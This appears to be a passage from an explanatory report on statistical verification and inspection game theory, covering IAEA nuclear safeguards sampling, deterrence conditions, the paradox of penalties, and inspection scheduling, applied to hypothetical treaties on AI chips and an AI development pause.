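| None | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 73% | 87% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 32% | 34% | 35% |

With a systematic error of 0.5%, measuring every container in the plant raises the detection probability by only 3 percentage points over a sample of 28. To achieve 95% detection with 5% false alarms, the systematic error σ_S has to be below δ/3.29, which for the powder is 0.19% of the contents. The IAEA target for the systematic error of COMPUCEA, a portable system that analyses samples on site, is slightly higher, at 0.2% for the uranium content of oxide powder. With a systematic error of 3%, the target for the handheld monitor on low-enriched hexafluoride, inspectors who measured all 12,000 containers would have an 8% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 5% if nothing were missing.

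The IAEA manual has a more serious example, a whole plant that makes mixed-oxide fuel. The systematic errors there have a combined standard deviation of 4.9 kg of plutonium, and the goal amount is 8 kg. With α at 5%, the alarm threshold can't be lower than 1.645 × 4.9, or about 8.1 kg. Inspectors would therefore miss a theft of 8 kg about half the time, however many measurements they make. For a theft of 5 kg, the manual compares a plan that analyses 427 samples with one that analyses 287, and both have a detection probability of 17%.

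Burr and colleagues calculate that inspectors need a standard deviation of 8/3.3, or about 2.4 kg, to detect the loss of 8 kg with 95% probability and 5% false alarms. At this plant, no sample would be large enough unless the systematic errors fell by half. Measuring reference standards can reveal part of a systematic error, which inspectors can then correct, but an unknown "residual bias" remains, according to the IAEA glossary.

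This limit grows with the size of the plant. A systematic error of 0.2% amounts to 480 kg of the 240,000 kg of uranium in the powder stratum, and would be 960 kg for a stratum twice as large. The goal amount doesn't grow with the plant, so small thefts are hardest to detect at the largest plants.

The IAEA also has to estimate measurement errors, which it does by comparing pairs of measurements that an operator and an inspector made on the same items in earlier inspections. In simulations by Burr and colleagues, the estimate of the required sample size was typically off by about 13 items with only 4 earlier pairs, and by 6 to 8 items with longer records. They also found that D varies more when items differ in content and measurement errors grow in proportion to that content. In one example, with contents that varied by 50%, the standard deviation of D was 15% larger than a simpler model predicted.

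### Detection from two cylinders to five hundred

The 1982 manual treats gross, medium and small thefts as separate cases. The method of Bevill and colleagues covers the whole range in one calculation, which combines the chance of selecting a defective item with the chance of recognising it.

Suppose that an instrument has a relative error s, and that a fraction f of an item's content is missing. The measured values then vary around 1 − f times the declared content. With the IAEA's threshold of three standard deviations, the probability of an alarm is

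1 − Φ((3s − f) / ((1 − f)s)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

At the enrichment plant, the inspectors use three methods to measure some of the 500 cylinders of enriched uranium: one with an error of 15% on 25 cylinders, one with an error of 2% on another 12, and one with an error of 0.1% on 7 more. If the diverter takes the full 75 kg of uranium-235 from the 500 cylinders, the formula gives the following detection probabilities.

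| Cylinders with missing uranium | Share missing from each | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 17% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 16% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 33% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 43% |
| 100 | 1.25% | 80% |
| 500 | 0.25% | 93% |

The diverter does slightly better here by taking from three cylinders than from two, the fewest possible. With three, the loss from each is just below the 45% that would normally trigger an alarm on the roughest instrument. That instrument makes more than half of the measurements and would detect such a loss only 35% of the time, which slightly outweighs the added risk of tampering with a third cylinder. The detection probability can rise and fall several times as the number of cylinders increases, so the IAEA has to calculate it for many different numbers of cylinders to find the worst case.

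Finding the diverter's best strategy is harder when the diverter can divert from several strata. The detection probability jumps at some points, so standard optimisation methods can miss it. Bevill and colleagues therefore checked 810,000 combinations for their three strata, which took 15 seconds. They also tested a faster method that combines the strata one at a time and discards inferior combinations along the way.

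The figures at the bottom of the table are probably too high, because the formula treats all errors as random. When the diverter takes 0.25% from every cylinder, each of the 7 most precise measurements has a 31% chance of raising an alarm, and if their errors are independent, at least one usually will. If the whole 0.1% error were systematic, either all seven would raise an alarm or none would, and the detection probability would drop from 93% to about 35%. Burr and colleagues include errors shared between items in their version of the calculation.

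### Item tests combined with the D statistic

The IAEA's sampling plans assume that inspectors judge each item separately. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* considers plans that also apply the D statistic to each stratum. It describes D as better at detecting bias defects and examines whether inspectors who use both tests could take smaller samples and still reach the required detection probability.

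D can detect a theft that item tests would probably miss. Assume again that a diverter takes 125 g from every container of powder, and that the inspector measures 28 of them with a random error of 1% and no systematic error. Item tests with a threshold of three standard deviations have a 22% chance of detecting the theft and a 3.7% chance of a false alarm. A D test with the same false alarm probability has a 94% chance of detecting it, which falls to 69% if there is also a systematic error of 0.2%.

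When the inspector uses both tests, either one can falsely accuse an honest operator. If the false alarm probability is 3.7% for the item tests and 5% for the D test, the chance of at least one false alarm could be almost 9%. To keep the total at 5%, the inspector has to raise at least one threshold, and that test then misses more thefts.

How much inspectors can reduce their samples also depends on which theft from a stratum is hardest to detect. If the full 75 kg is stolen from the enriched cylinders, the theft is hardest to detect when it all comes from three of them. The 44 measurements have only a 24% chance of including at least one of those three, and no analysis can detect a theft from cylinders that nobody measured. Inspectors can therefore raise the probability of detecting this theft only by measuring more cylinders.

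## One inspection as a game: how much detection deters cheating

The IAEA calculates all its sample sizes from a target, such as a 95% chance of detecting the theft of a goal amount. Statistics alone can't determine what that target should be. A much lower chance of detection may deter a diverter with a lot to lose, and game theorists can calculate how low if they know what the diverter stands to gain and lose.

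In their survey chapter *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treat an inspection as an extension of a statistical test. Whether the inspectee cheats depends on the test's error probabilities, α and β, and on the payoffs.

### Payoffs for the two sides

In the simplest version, one inspector inspects one inspectee once. The payoffs below are from *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), with two letters changed.

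| Outcome | Payoff to the inspectee | Payoff to the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, no alarm | 0 | 0 |
| Compliance, false alarm | −h | −e |
| Violation, detected | −b | −a |
| Violation, undetected | +g | −c |

All the letters stand for positive numbers. For a chip producer, g might be the extra profit from selling accelerators without usage meters, b the loss from fines and lost export licences if an inspector finds out, and h the cost of halted shipments while a false accusation is cleared up. In the model, h is assumed to be smaller than b.

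The inspector loses least from a false alarm (e), more from a detected violation (a), and most from an undetected violation (c), so e < a < c. Even a detected violation is worse for the inspector than compliance, because the inspector's main aim is to deter cheating. The model leaves out the cost of the inspection.

### The condition for compliance

Suppose that the inspection is certain to take place and that the inspectee knows α and β.

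1. An inspectee who complies faces a false alarm with probability α, so the expected payoff is −hα.
2. An inspectee who cheats loses b with probability 1 − β and gains g with probability β. The expected payoff is −b(1 − β) + gβ.
3. Compliance is at least as good as cheating if −hα ≥ −b(1 − β) + gβ.
4. Collecting the terms in 1 − β gives

1 − β ≥ (g + hα)/(g + b).

Without false alarms, the right-hand side is g/(g + b). If the inspectee would lose as much from detection as it would gain from success, the inspector needs a detection probability of 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, 10% is enough.

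False alarms raise the detection probability needed to deter cheating, because a producer that may be accused even when it is honest has less to lose by cheating.

Suppose g = 1, b = 4, h = 0.5 and α = 0.05. The payoffs can be in any unit because only their ratios affect the answer. The required detection probability is (1 + 0.025)/5, or 20.5%, compared with 20% if there were no false alarms. The difference is larger when false alarms are frequent and harmful. With α = 0.3 and h = 2, the inspector would need 32%.

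A small sample can achieve a 20.5% chance of detection. If the producer has altered 1% of a very large batch, n random tests all miss the altered units with probability 0.99^n. The inspector therefore needs 23 tests for a detection probability above 20.5%, and 299 for one above 95%. (For a shipment of 10,000 chips with 100 altered units, 294 tests are enough to exceed 95%.) Deterring the violation takes about one-thirteenth as many tests as detecting it with 95% probability.

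By the same condition, if we ignore false alarms, the IAEA's low verification level of 20% deters a diverter who would lose at least four times the possible gain. The medium level of 50% deters one who would lose at least as much as the possible gain, and the high level of 90% deters one who would lose at least a ninth of it.

### Why a treaty might still want 299 tests

A producer who cheats despite the 23 tests has a 79% chance of going undetected. The plan works only by deterring cheating, so it offers little protection if the producer miscalculates or values the gain from cheating more than the inspector assumed.

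The larger sample leaves far more room for such mistakes. With b at 4, 23 tests deter a producer only if the gain is at most 1.01, so an inspector who underestimated the gain by even 2% would fail to deter cheating. With 299 tests, the producer would still be deterred if the gain were as high as 76.

Other parties to the treaty may also want evidence that the chips comply. Suppose they initially see a 10% chance that the producer has altered 1% of the batch, and false alarms are impossible. If 23 tests find nothing, that chance falls only to 8.1%. After 299 clean tests, it falls to 0.5%.

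A producer could also respond to the small sample by altering fewer chips. If 0.5% of the batch is altered, 23 tests have an 11% chance of finding an altered chip. If the gain also halves, to 0.5, while the penalty stays at 4, the producer can expect a payoff of about +0.01 from cheating and −0.025 from complying. A plan that barely deters a violation of one size may therefore leave smaller ones slightly profitable, unless the penalty shrinks less than the gain and the inspector tests more chips than the minimum.

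### When the inspector has made no commitment

So far, we have assumed that the inspection always takes place. If the inspector can instead decide at the last moment whether to inspect, compliance is no longer stable. An inspector who is sure that the producer complies has no reason to inspect, since an inspection could turn up nothing but a false alarm. But a producer who expects no inspection will cheat, an inspector who expects cheating will inspect, and a producer who expects an inspection will comply.

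The game does have a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. It is a mixed equilibrium, meaning that each side chooses at random between its two options. Each side's probabilities make the other side indifferent between its options, because a side that preferred one option would always choose it.

Let v be the probability that the inspectee cheats and p the probability that the inspector inspects.

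1. An inspection turns an undetected violation into a detected one with probability v(1 − β), which saves the inspector c − a. It causes a false alarm with probability (1 − v)α, which costs e. The inspector is indifferent if v(1 − β)(c − a) = (1 − v)αe.
2. Solving for v gives v = αe/(αe + (1 − β)(c − a)).
3. The inspectee expects g − p(1 − β)(g + b) from cheating and −phα from complying. These are equal if p = g/((1 − β)(g + b) − hα).

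The probability of cheating depends on the inspector's payoffs and the accuracy of the test. The inspectee's gain and penalty affect only how often the inspector inspects.

Suppose an inspection consists of the 299 tests, so that 1 − β is 95%, and α is 5%. Suppose also that the inspector loses 1 from a false alarm, 5 from a detected violation and 9 from an undetected violation. The producer then cheats with probability 1.3%, and the inspector inspects with probability 21.2%. If the treaty doubles the penalty from 4 to 8, the probability of inspection falls to 11.7%, but the probability of cheating stays at 1.3%.

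This is the paradox of penalties, which the political scientist George Tsebelis popularized in the late 1980s. A heavier penalty would deter cheating if inspections stayed as frequent, but the inspector responds by inspecting less. Making inspections more attractive to the inspector does reduce cheating in this equilibrium. Halving the inspector's loss from a false alarm halves the probability of cheating to about 0.65%. If each inspection itself lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.2, the producer cheats more often, with probability 6.5%.

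*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in training AI models, where stronger penalties for bad answers weaken the incentive to audit them.

The paradox disappears if the inspector keeps the fine. Avenhaus analyses ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where the city treasurer had complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In the model's equilibrium, the transport authority checks a passenger with probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, and a passenger dodges the fare with probability equal to the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of 3, a fine of 60 and a cost of 1.50 per check, the authority checks 5% of passengers and 2.5% don't pay. Doubling the fine halves both figures, because each detected dodger brings the authority more money. A treaty inspectorate that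 receives nothing from the sanctions has no such incentive.

### The paradox in the laboratory

Heiko Rauhut, a sociologist, tested the prediction with students at the University of Leipzig. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes the experiment, in which 196 people made 5,880 decisions. The participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz. The computer then made half of them inspectees and half inspectors for 30 rounds, in newly drawn groups with two of each.

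In each round, each inspectee could steal from the other one in the group. The thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspector could spend 5 points to check one inspectee, and received 10 for catching a thief. The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions started with the low penalty and the others with the high one, to separate the effect of the penalty from that of experience.

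In the mixed equilibrium, inspectees steal half the time under either penalty, while inspectors check 83% of the time under the low penalty and 20% under the high one. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the single-round averages.

| | Predicted | Low penalty first | High penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
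| Inspection, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The inspectors checked less often when the penalty was high, as the theory predicts, but the drop was much smaller than predicted. Theft also fell, which the theory rules out. In *Crime and Punishment*, a set of slides on the same experiment, Rauhut (2006) estimated that the high penalty reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15.

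Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are imperfect strategists. They simulated players who learn from experience, and the results matched the data well when a random component made up about half of each decision. Without randomness, the simulated players reproduced the theoretical prediction on average. They acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of randomness they chose. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, adds that people learn slowly in such games, so 30 rounds may have been too few to reach the equilibrium.

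A later experiment with 200 participants varied the inspectors' reward instead of the penalty. In theory, a higher reward should reduce crime without changing the frequency of inspections. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, found that crime did fall, but inspections also became more frequent. In both experiments, participants responded to the other side's incentives, as the theory predicts, but also to their own.

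Given these results, penalties are probably of some use in practice. But the participants were students playing for small sums. A chip company or a government can hire analysts to work out the inspector's incentives, so it could behave more as the theory predicts than the students did.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) offers another reason why heavy penalties might work. In its model, citizens and inspectors copy others who have done better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall endlessly around the mixed equilibrium. In small populations, chance fluctuations eventually end the cycle, leaving either all citizens as criminals or none.

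The crime-free ending is more likely when penalties are either high or barely larger than the gain from crime. Penalties in between give the worst results. When inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the size of the penalty makes no difference. The model is weak evidence about how chip producers would respond, because a few producers facing one inspectorate don't much resemble a crowd of people imitating one another.

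### Committing to inspect

An inspector can avoid the paradox by publicly committing to a plan before the inspectee decides. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) credits this idea, called inspector leadership, to Maschler.

In the example with 299 tests, suppose the inspector commits to inspecting with a probability just above 21.2%. The producer is then better off complying, and the commitment prevents the inspector from exploiting this by not inspecting. The probability of cheating falls from 1.3% to zero, although the inspector inspects practically as often as before. The inspector's expected loss falls from 0.117, caused by occasional cheating, to 0.011, caused by false alarms alone. Von Stengel's published version (2016) extends this result to inspections spread over time. The inspector commits to the same random schedule as without commitment, and the inspectee complies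 as long as inspections remain.

At exactly 21.2%, the producer is indifferent between cheating and complying. The producer still complies in equilibrium, because the inspector could always make complying strictly better by promising slightly more than 21.2%.

Avenhaus also solves a version in which the inspector always inspects and instead announces the false alarm probability, α. The inspector's best choice is the smallest α that still satisfies the condition for compliance, because a lower α would raise β enough to make cheating worthwhile, while a higher α would cause more false alarms with no added deterrence.

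In the uranium powder example, with 28 measurements and no systematic error, an alarm threshold of 62 g per container gave α and β of 5% each. With the same payoffs as before (g = 1, b = 4, h = 0.5), an inspector who cared only about deterrence could raise the threshold to 157 g. The false alarm probability would fall to about 1 in 60,000. The inspector would detect an evenly spread theft of 1,500 kg only 20% of the time, but in the model that is enough to prevent the theft.

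Officials and political scientists have often objected that such models assume a state might cheat on an agreement it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that the assumption is necessary because an analyst cannot show that compliance is the state's best choice without calculating what the state would get from a violation.

Making the commitment believable is harder. Once the producer has complied, the inspection has served its purpose, so an inspector short of money will be tempted to skip it. Cochard, Le Gallo and Franckx (2015), in *Regulation of Pollution in the Laboratory*, studied this temptation in an experiment where environmental agencies could announce frequent inspections and then secretly carry out fewer. They compared purely random inspections with a policy of first measuring the overall level of pollution. The preliminary measurement made regulation more efficient, but by less than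 expected when the agency couldn't commit itself in advance.

A treaty could make the promise easier to believe by fixing the number of tests and letting the parties verify that inspectors carried them out. But inspectors would then lose the freedom to respond to new information. *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) concludes that committing in advance isn't always better for the enforcer than adjusting enforcement to the violations that occur. The better choice depends on how strongly each side responds to the other.

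### A pause in AI development

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies this kind of reasoning to agreements between rival AI powers. In the paper, two countries, one six months ahead of the other, agree to stop developing more capable AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either could secretly keep developing more capable AI, and monitoring might reveal this in time for the other to restart its own programme.

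The payoffs to each country, before the cost of monitoring, are 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 for a secret advance that goes unanswered, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. If monitoring reveals a secret advance in time, the result is an open race. A successful violation therefore gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7, and a detected one loses 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. The model has no false alarms, so the condition for compliance requires a detection probability of

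0.7/(0.7 + 1.5) = 31.8%.

A detection probability of about 32% is thus enough to deter a secret advance. But a country that attempted one anyway at that level of monitoring would succeed about 68% of the time.

Detection has to come within a response window, the time the other country has before the secret advance becomes decisive. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause. Monitoring that takes 31 months on average to produce a finding has a 32% chance of producing one within the first 12 months.

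Each country's monitoring cost is proportional to the intensity of the monitoring, and no country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. At the cost Gan assumes, the most monitoring the countries would accept at the start has a 49% chance of detecting an advance in time. A 95% chance would cost each country 6.7, more than four times the gain, so in this example no country would sign a treaty that required near-certain detection.

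The window for detection also shrinks during the pause, because computing capacity keeps growing and a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. After 24 months, the follower would need 5.7 months to catch up with the leader. The countries still need a 32% chance of detection, but in less than half the original time, which takes about twice as much monitoring. In the main example, they stop being willing to do the monitoring this requires after 18.9 months.

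These numbers come from assumptions, and Gan describes the national payoffs as illustrative. The payoffs combine development costs and probabilities of catastrophe with values for survival and strategic control, and those two values are not based on evidence. If a successful secret advance were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, the threshold would rise from 32% to 50%.

The model also assumes that findings are always true and public, that a country can't stop a secret programme once it has begun, and that a timely response fully restores the open race. The leader's own 12-month window is another assumption. The model covers a single round of decisions, in which computing capacity doubles every six months, and it treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the main scenario, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses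 top human experts, so the cheating would not be decisive if only that final milestone mattered.

The agreement may fail even when all the assumptions hold, because racing is also an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too.

### Penalties that may never come

All these thresholds depend on how much the violator loses if detected. Avenhaus assumes that a violation "if observed, will incur punishment", and the condition for compliance treats the size of that punishment as known. For a company under domestic law, a statute can set the fine. When the violator is a state, other governments have to decide how to respond, and responding often does them some harm too.

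Let q be the probability that punishment follows detection, and suppose that an unpunished violator keeps the gain g. The expected payoff from cheating is then g − q(1 − β)(g + b), and the condition for compliance becomes

q(1 − β) ≥ (g + hα)/(g + b).

The inspectee therefore weighs the punishment together with the probability of detection. The table applies this to the earlier example, with 1% of a large batch altered and g = 1, b = 4, h = 0.5 and α = 0.05.

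| Chance that detection leads to punishment | Detection probability needed | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.5% | 23 |
| 50% | 41% | 53 |
| 25% | 82% | 171 |
| 22% | 93% | 268 |
| 20% | Over 100% | No number is enough |

A plan with 23 tests deters cheating only if punishment is practically certain to follow detection, whereas a plan with 299 tests still deters if punishment follows 22% of the time. If it follows less than 20.5% of the time, even testing every chip would not deter the producer. Deterrence depends on how likely the producer thinks punishment is, so a government that intends to punish but has a record of backing down may need more inspections than it would if the producer knew its intentions.

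Gan's model shows why a government might not carry out a threat to punish cheating. The only punishment in the model is that the other country restarts its own AI programme, which raises the risk of catastrophe for both. After discovering a violation, that country gets a payoff of 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from continuing to wait, so its threat is credible. But this assumes that an open race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. If that chance were above 53% and the other values were unchanged, the country would rather wait. A more dangerous race would therefore be a harsher punishment for the violator, but the other country would be less willing to impose it.

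The scenario the model is based on is much riskier than the main example. Racing instead of pausing at the start has an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a pause that lasts the full 36 months. With those figures, the leader would not restart after discovering a violation, so no amount of monitoring could deter one. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. The countries can then sustain the agreement only until month 10.4, when the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive.

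Penalties for altering chips could have the same weakness. A country that relies on a producer's accelerators would hurt its own companies by banning them, and the producer would know this. Smaller penalties that do little harm to the punishing country, such as withholding payment for the batch in question, could deter better than a ban nobody expects it to impose. The parties could also agree in advance on the response to each kind of finding, so that a government would have to break its commitment to ignore a violation.

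## Repeated inspections of a production line

A chip factory ships accelerators all year, and inspectors can't be there every month. The producer sees when they come and can time its cheating around their visits. If an agreement allows four visits a year and the inspector makes the fourth in August, the producer can alter every batch from September to December without risking an inspection.

Game theorists have studied this problem since the Cold War. In the RAND Corporation memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events. His examples included seismic events under a nuclear test ban and an assembly line under an agreement limiting military production.

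### Dresher's game

The game lasts n periods, and the inspector has m inspections to use. The inspectee may violate at most once. In each period, the two sides decide simultaneously whether to inspect and whether to violate. The inspectee sees every inspection, so it knows how many are left. An inspection always detects a violation in the same period but never an earlier one, as if each month's chips left the factory before the next month began.

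The inspector receives +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none, and the inspectee receives the opposite. The value v(n, m) is the inspector's expected payoff when both sides play as well as they can. The first period then looks like this, from the inspector's point of view:

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | v(n − 1, m − 1) | +1 |
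| Inspector stays away | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

The two entries on the left are values of shorter games, so the solution starts with the shortest games and works up. If no inspections are left, the inspectee violates without being caught and the value is −1. If there are enough inspections for all remaining periods, the inspectee complies and the value is 0.

The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection.

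1. If the inspector visits in the first period and the inspectee complies, the second period is unguarded. The payoff is −1.
2. If the inspector stays away and the inspectee complies, the inspector can visit in the second period. The payoff is 0.
3. Let p be the probability of a visit in the first period. The inspector's expected payoff is −p if the inspectee complies in that period, and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if it violates.
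4. The two are equal at p = 1/3, where both are −1/3. At any other p, one of them is lower, and the inspectee would choose that one.

The inspector therefore visits in the first period with probability 1/3, and the value is −1/3. A similar calculation shows that the inspectee violates in the first period with probability 1/3. Overall, the inspector catches a violation with probability 1/9 and misses one with probability 4/9, and no violation occurs in the remaining 4/9 of cases.

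The recursion assumes the inspector knows whether a violation has already happened, but an inspector who did not inspect at the time would not know. In this game the inspector gains nothing from this knowledge, because the inspectee can violate only once and nothing the inspector does afterward changes the payoff. The inspector can therefore act as if the violation were still to come.

### The solution for any number of periods

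Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* gives an explicit solution for a penalty of any size. Let the gain from an undetected violation be 1 and the loss from a detected one be b, and define

s(n, m) = b^m + C(n, 1) × b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m).

The value of the game is −C(n − 1, m)/s(n, m), and the inspector visits in the first period with probability s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m). In later periods, the inspector applies the same formula to the periods and inspections that remain. With n = 2, m = 1 and b = 1, s(2, 1) is 3, so the probability of a first-period visit is 1/3 and the value is −1/3, as before.

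The penalty affects when the inspector should come. Suppose the inspector makes one visit in 12 months. If detection stopped the cheating but carried no penalty, the inspector should choose each month with equal probability. If b is 4, as in the earlier example of a chip producer, the probability is 1/16 for each month from January to November and 5/16 for December. A heavy penalty makes even a small risk of detection unattractive, so the inspector can leave the visit until December more often.

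A producer might also cheat more than once. In Von Stengel's extension, the inspectee intends up to k violations, keeps the reward from each successful one, and has to stop when the inspector catches one. The rewards can differ. For a state that steals nuclear material in instalments, the last theft might be worth the most because it completes a bomb. If r_i is the reward for the i-th violation, the value becomes

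−(r_1 × C(n − 1, m) + r_2 × C(n − 2, m) + … + r_k × C(n − k, m))/s(n, m).

The inspector's probabilities don't depend on the number of violations or their rewards. This is useful because an inspector can't know how often the producer has cheated between visits. But the result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the reward at stake. If the fine were the same for batches of very different value, the best schedule would depend on undiscovered violations.

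### Announcing the schedule

So far, the inspector has gained whatever the inspectee lost. This no longer holds if even a detected violation is a failure for the inspector. In that case, a binding announcement helps the inspector, as it did with a single inspection. In each period, a "roulette wheel" that the inspectee can verify determines whether an inspection takes place, with the same probabilities as before. The inspectee then complies as long as inspections remain.

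In the game with two periods and one inspection, let the inspector's loss be 1 for an undetected violation and 1/2 for a detected one. Without a commitment, the inspector's expected loss is 2/3. With a commitment, it is 1/3, because a violation then occurs only if the random draw places the inspection in the first period.

The commitment doesn't protect the periods after the last visit. The next table applies the formulas to 12 monthly batches with b = 4 and assumes that a visit always detects an altered batch. Its last column shows what happens if the inspector instead picks the months at random, with every set of months equally likely.

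| Visits per year | Chance of a visit in January | Chance that visits run out before December | Same chance with a simple lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 69% | 92% |
| 2 | 12% | 42% | 83% |
| 3 | 16% | 22% | 75% |
| 4 | 18% | 10% | 67% |
| 5 | 19% | 3% | 58% |
| 6 | 20% | 0.8% | 50% |

The third column is also the probability that the producer cheats. With four visits, holding visits back according to the formula reduces this probability from 67% to 10%. It reaches zero only if the inspector can visit every month.

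### When the harm grows with time

Dresher's inspector can catch a violation only in the period when it happens. In other situations, the harm grows until someone finds the violation. An accelerator without a usage meter, for example, can do unrecorded work for as long as it runs.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, find both "timely" and "early" detection in the IAEA's stated objective. Timely detection means detection by a deadline, which ranges from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. Early detection means that sooner is always better, so the diverter's payoff is the time until detection.

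Suppose a full check at the end of each year finds any diversion, and the inspector can make one interim visit, after the first, second or third quarter. If the diverter must fix a starting date in advance, the inspector should choose the three dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The expected time to detection is then 11/6 quarters, or 5.5 months, whether the diverter starts at the beginning of the year or after the first or second quarter.

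A diverter who can watch for the visit does slightly better. If the visit comes after j quarters, a diversion that began in January goes undetected for j quarters, and one that begins as soon as the inspector leaves goes undetected for 4 − j. The inspector's best strategy is to make j average 2, so the expected time to detection is 2 quarters, or 6 months.

The condition for deterrence also changes. If the gain from diversion grows steadily with time, the diverter complies when the gain per quarter times the expected number of quarters to detection is less than the penalty.

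Avenhaus and Krieger apply the model to stores of used reactor fuel in Europe, where inspectors check the seals on casks and a diverter needs to open only one. The table is for a store of 100 casks, an expected detection time of two quarters, and a diverter who plans in advance.

| Interim visits per year | Seals checked per visit | Seals checked per year | Checking time per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
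| 1 | 84 | 84 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 46 | 138 | 3 hours 50 minutes |

A single visit requires the fewest checks and the least travel. But a one-day visit leaves only two or three hours for checking seals, so none of these plans fits into one day. And if the diverter can wait for the visit, the inspector would have to check all 100 seals in a single visit to achieve the same detection time.

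The IAEA makes some of its inspections hard to predict by holding them at random dates and times and giving the site only short notice, according to Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2021) in *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards*. *Examining Inspection Frequency under the State-Level Concept* (2018) explains that the agency can relax its timeliness goals for states where it is confident that there are no undeclared nuclear facilities.

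### A fixed number of visits or an average

*Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2018), presented at an IAEA symposium, compares two models that differ only in whether the inspector makes exactly k visits in L periods or a varying number with expected value k. In both, the inspectee knows k, sees the visits and violates exactly once, for a payoff of +1 if the violation goes undetected and −1 if it is detected. A visit in the same period as the violation misses it with probability β.

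The inspectee's expected payoff is 1 − 2(1 − β)k/L in both models. According to the slides, the variable number may cost more, but the fixed number has "no deterrence effect".

They also define success. Safeguards are effective if complying is the state's equilibrium strategy, and an inspection strategy is efficient if it achieves this at minimum cost. A high detection probability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for effectiveness. With a gain of g and a penalty of b, both models lead to the condition

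(k/L) × (1 − β) > g/(g + b),

which is the deterrence condition for a single inspection without false alarms, multiplied out by the chance k/L that a visit takes place. With g = 1, b = 4 and perfect detection, k has to exceed 2.4 visits in 12 months, so a fixed quota of three should be enough.

Yet in the earlier table, a quota of three visits leaves a 22% chance of cheating. The results differ because of when the inspectee decides whether to violate. Here it decides at the start of the year and can't back out of a decision to violate, which makes waiting risky. With two periods and one fixed visit, an inspectee that waits and sees no visit in the first period has to violate in the second, when the inspector is certain to come. In Dresher's game, it can still choose to comply at that point.

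According to Avenhaus and Krieger, practitioners object that an operator could wait for the last visit and then cheat. Avenhaus and Krieger call this objection faulty because waiting is not optimal in any of their games. But when the schedule is announced, Von Stengel's inspectee does wait for the last visit and then cheat. Dresher's assumption fits a chip producer better, because the producer can drop a plan to cheat at any time, so the practitioners are right to worry.

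### False alarms over many periods

Repeated inspections also make it more likely that an honest producer will be falsely accused. If each of 12 monthly tests has a false alarm probability of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. To keep the yearly probability at 5%, the inspector would have to reduce the monthly probability to 0.43%, which makes violations harder to detect.

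*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) analyses a game in which an inspector announces a complete test procedure in advance. The inspectee then decides whether to comply and, if not, how to divide a violation of a given total size among the periods.

If the payoffs don't depend on when an alarm occurs, only the overall α and β matter. The inspector chooses α as in a single announced inspection, then chooses the procedure with the lowest β for that α. The inspector has no reason to raise an alarm before the last period, since waiting only adds information.

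If time matters, the relevant quantities are the average run lengths, which are the average numbers of periods before an alarm. This result relies on an approximation for payoffs that change slowly with time. The inspector wants a long run when the producer complies and a short one when it cheats. For a monthly test with a 1% false-alarm probability (α) and a 20% chance of detecting a continuing violation, the average run lengths are 100 months if the producer complies and 5 months if it cheats. In equilibrium, the producer complies whether or not time matters.

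### A separate draw for every batch

The producer can exploit a fixed quota of visits if it can see each visit, knows how many remain and can put off its decision. An inspector can prevent this by deciding at random whether to inspect each monthly batch, independently and with the same probability. A fourth visit in a year then doesn't change the chance that any later batch is inspected.

With g = 1, b = 4 and perfect detection, inspecting each month with a probability just above 20% deters cheating in every month and takes an average of 2.4 visits a year. A producer that altered every batch would on average ship four before an inspector caught the fifth, and the penalty of 4 would cancel the gain from those four. A fixed quota of five visits, used as well as possible, still leaves a 3% chance of cheating.

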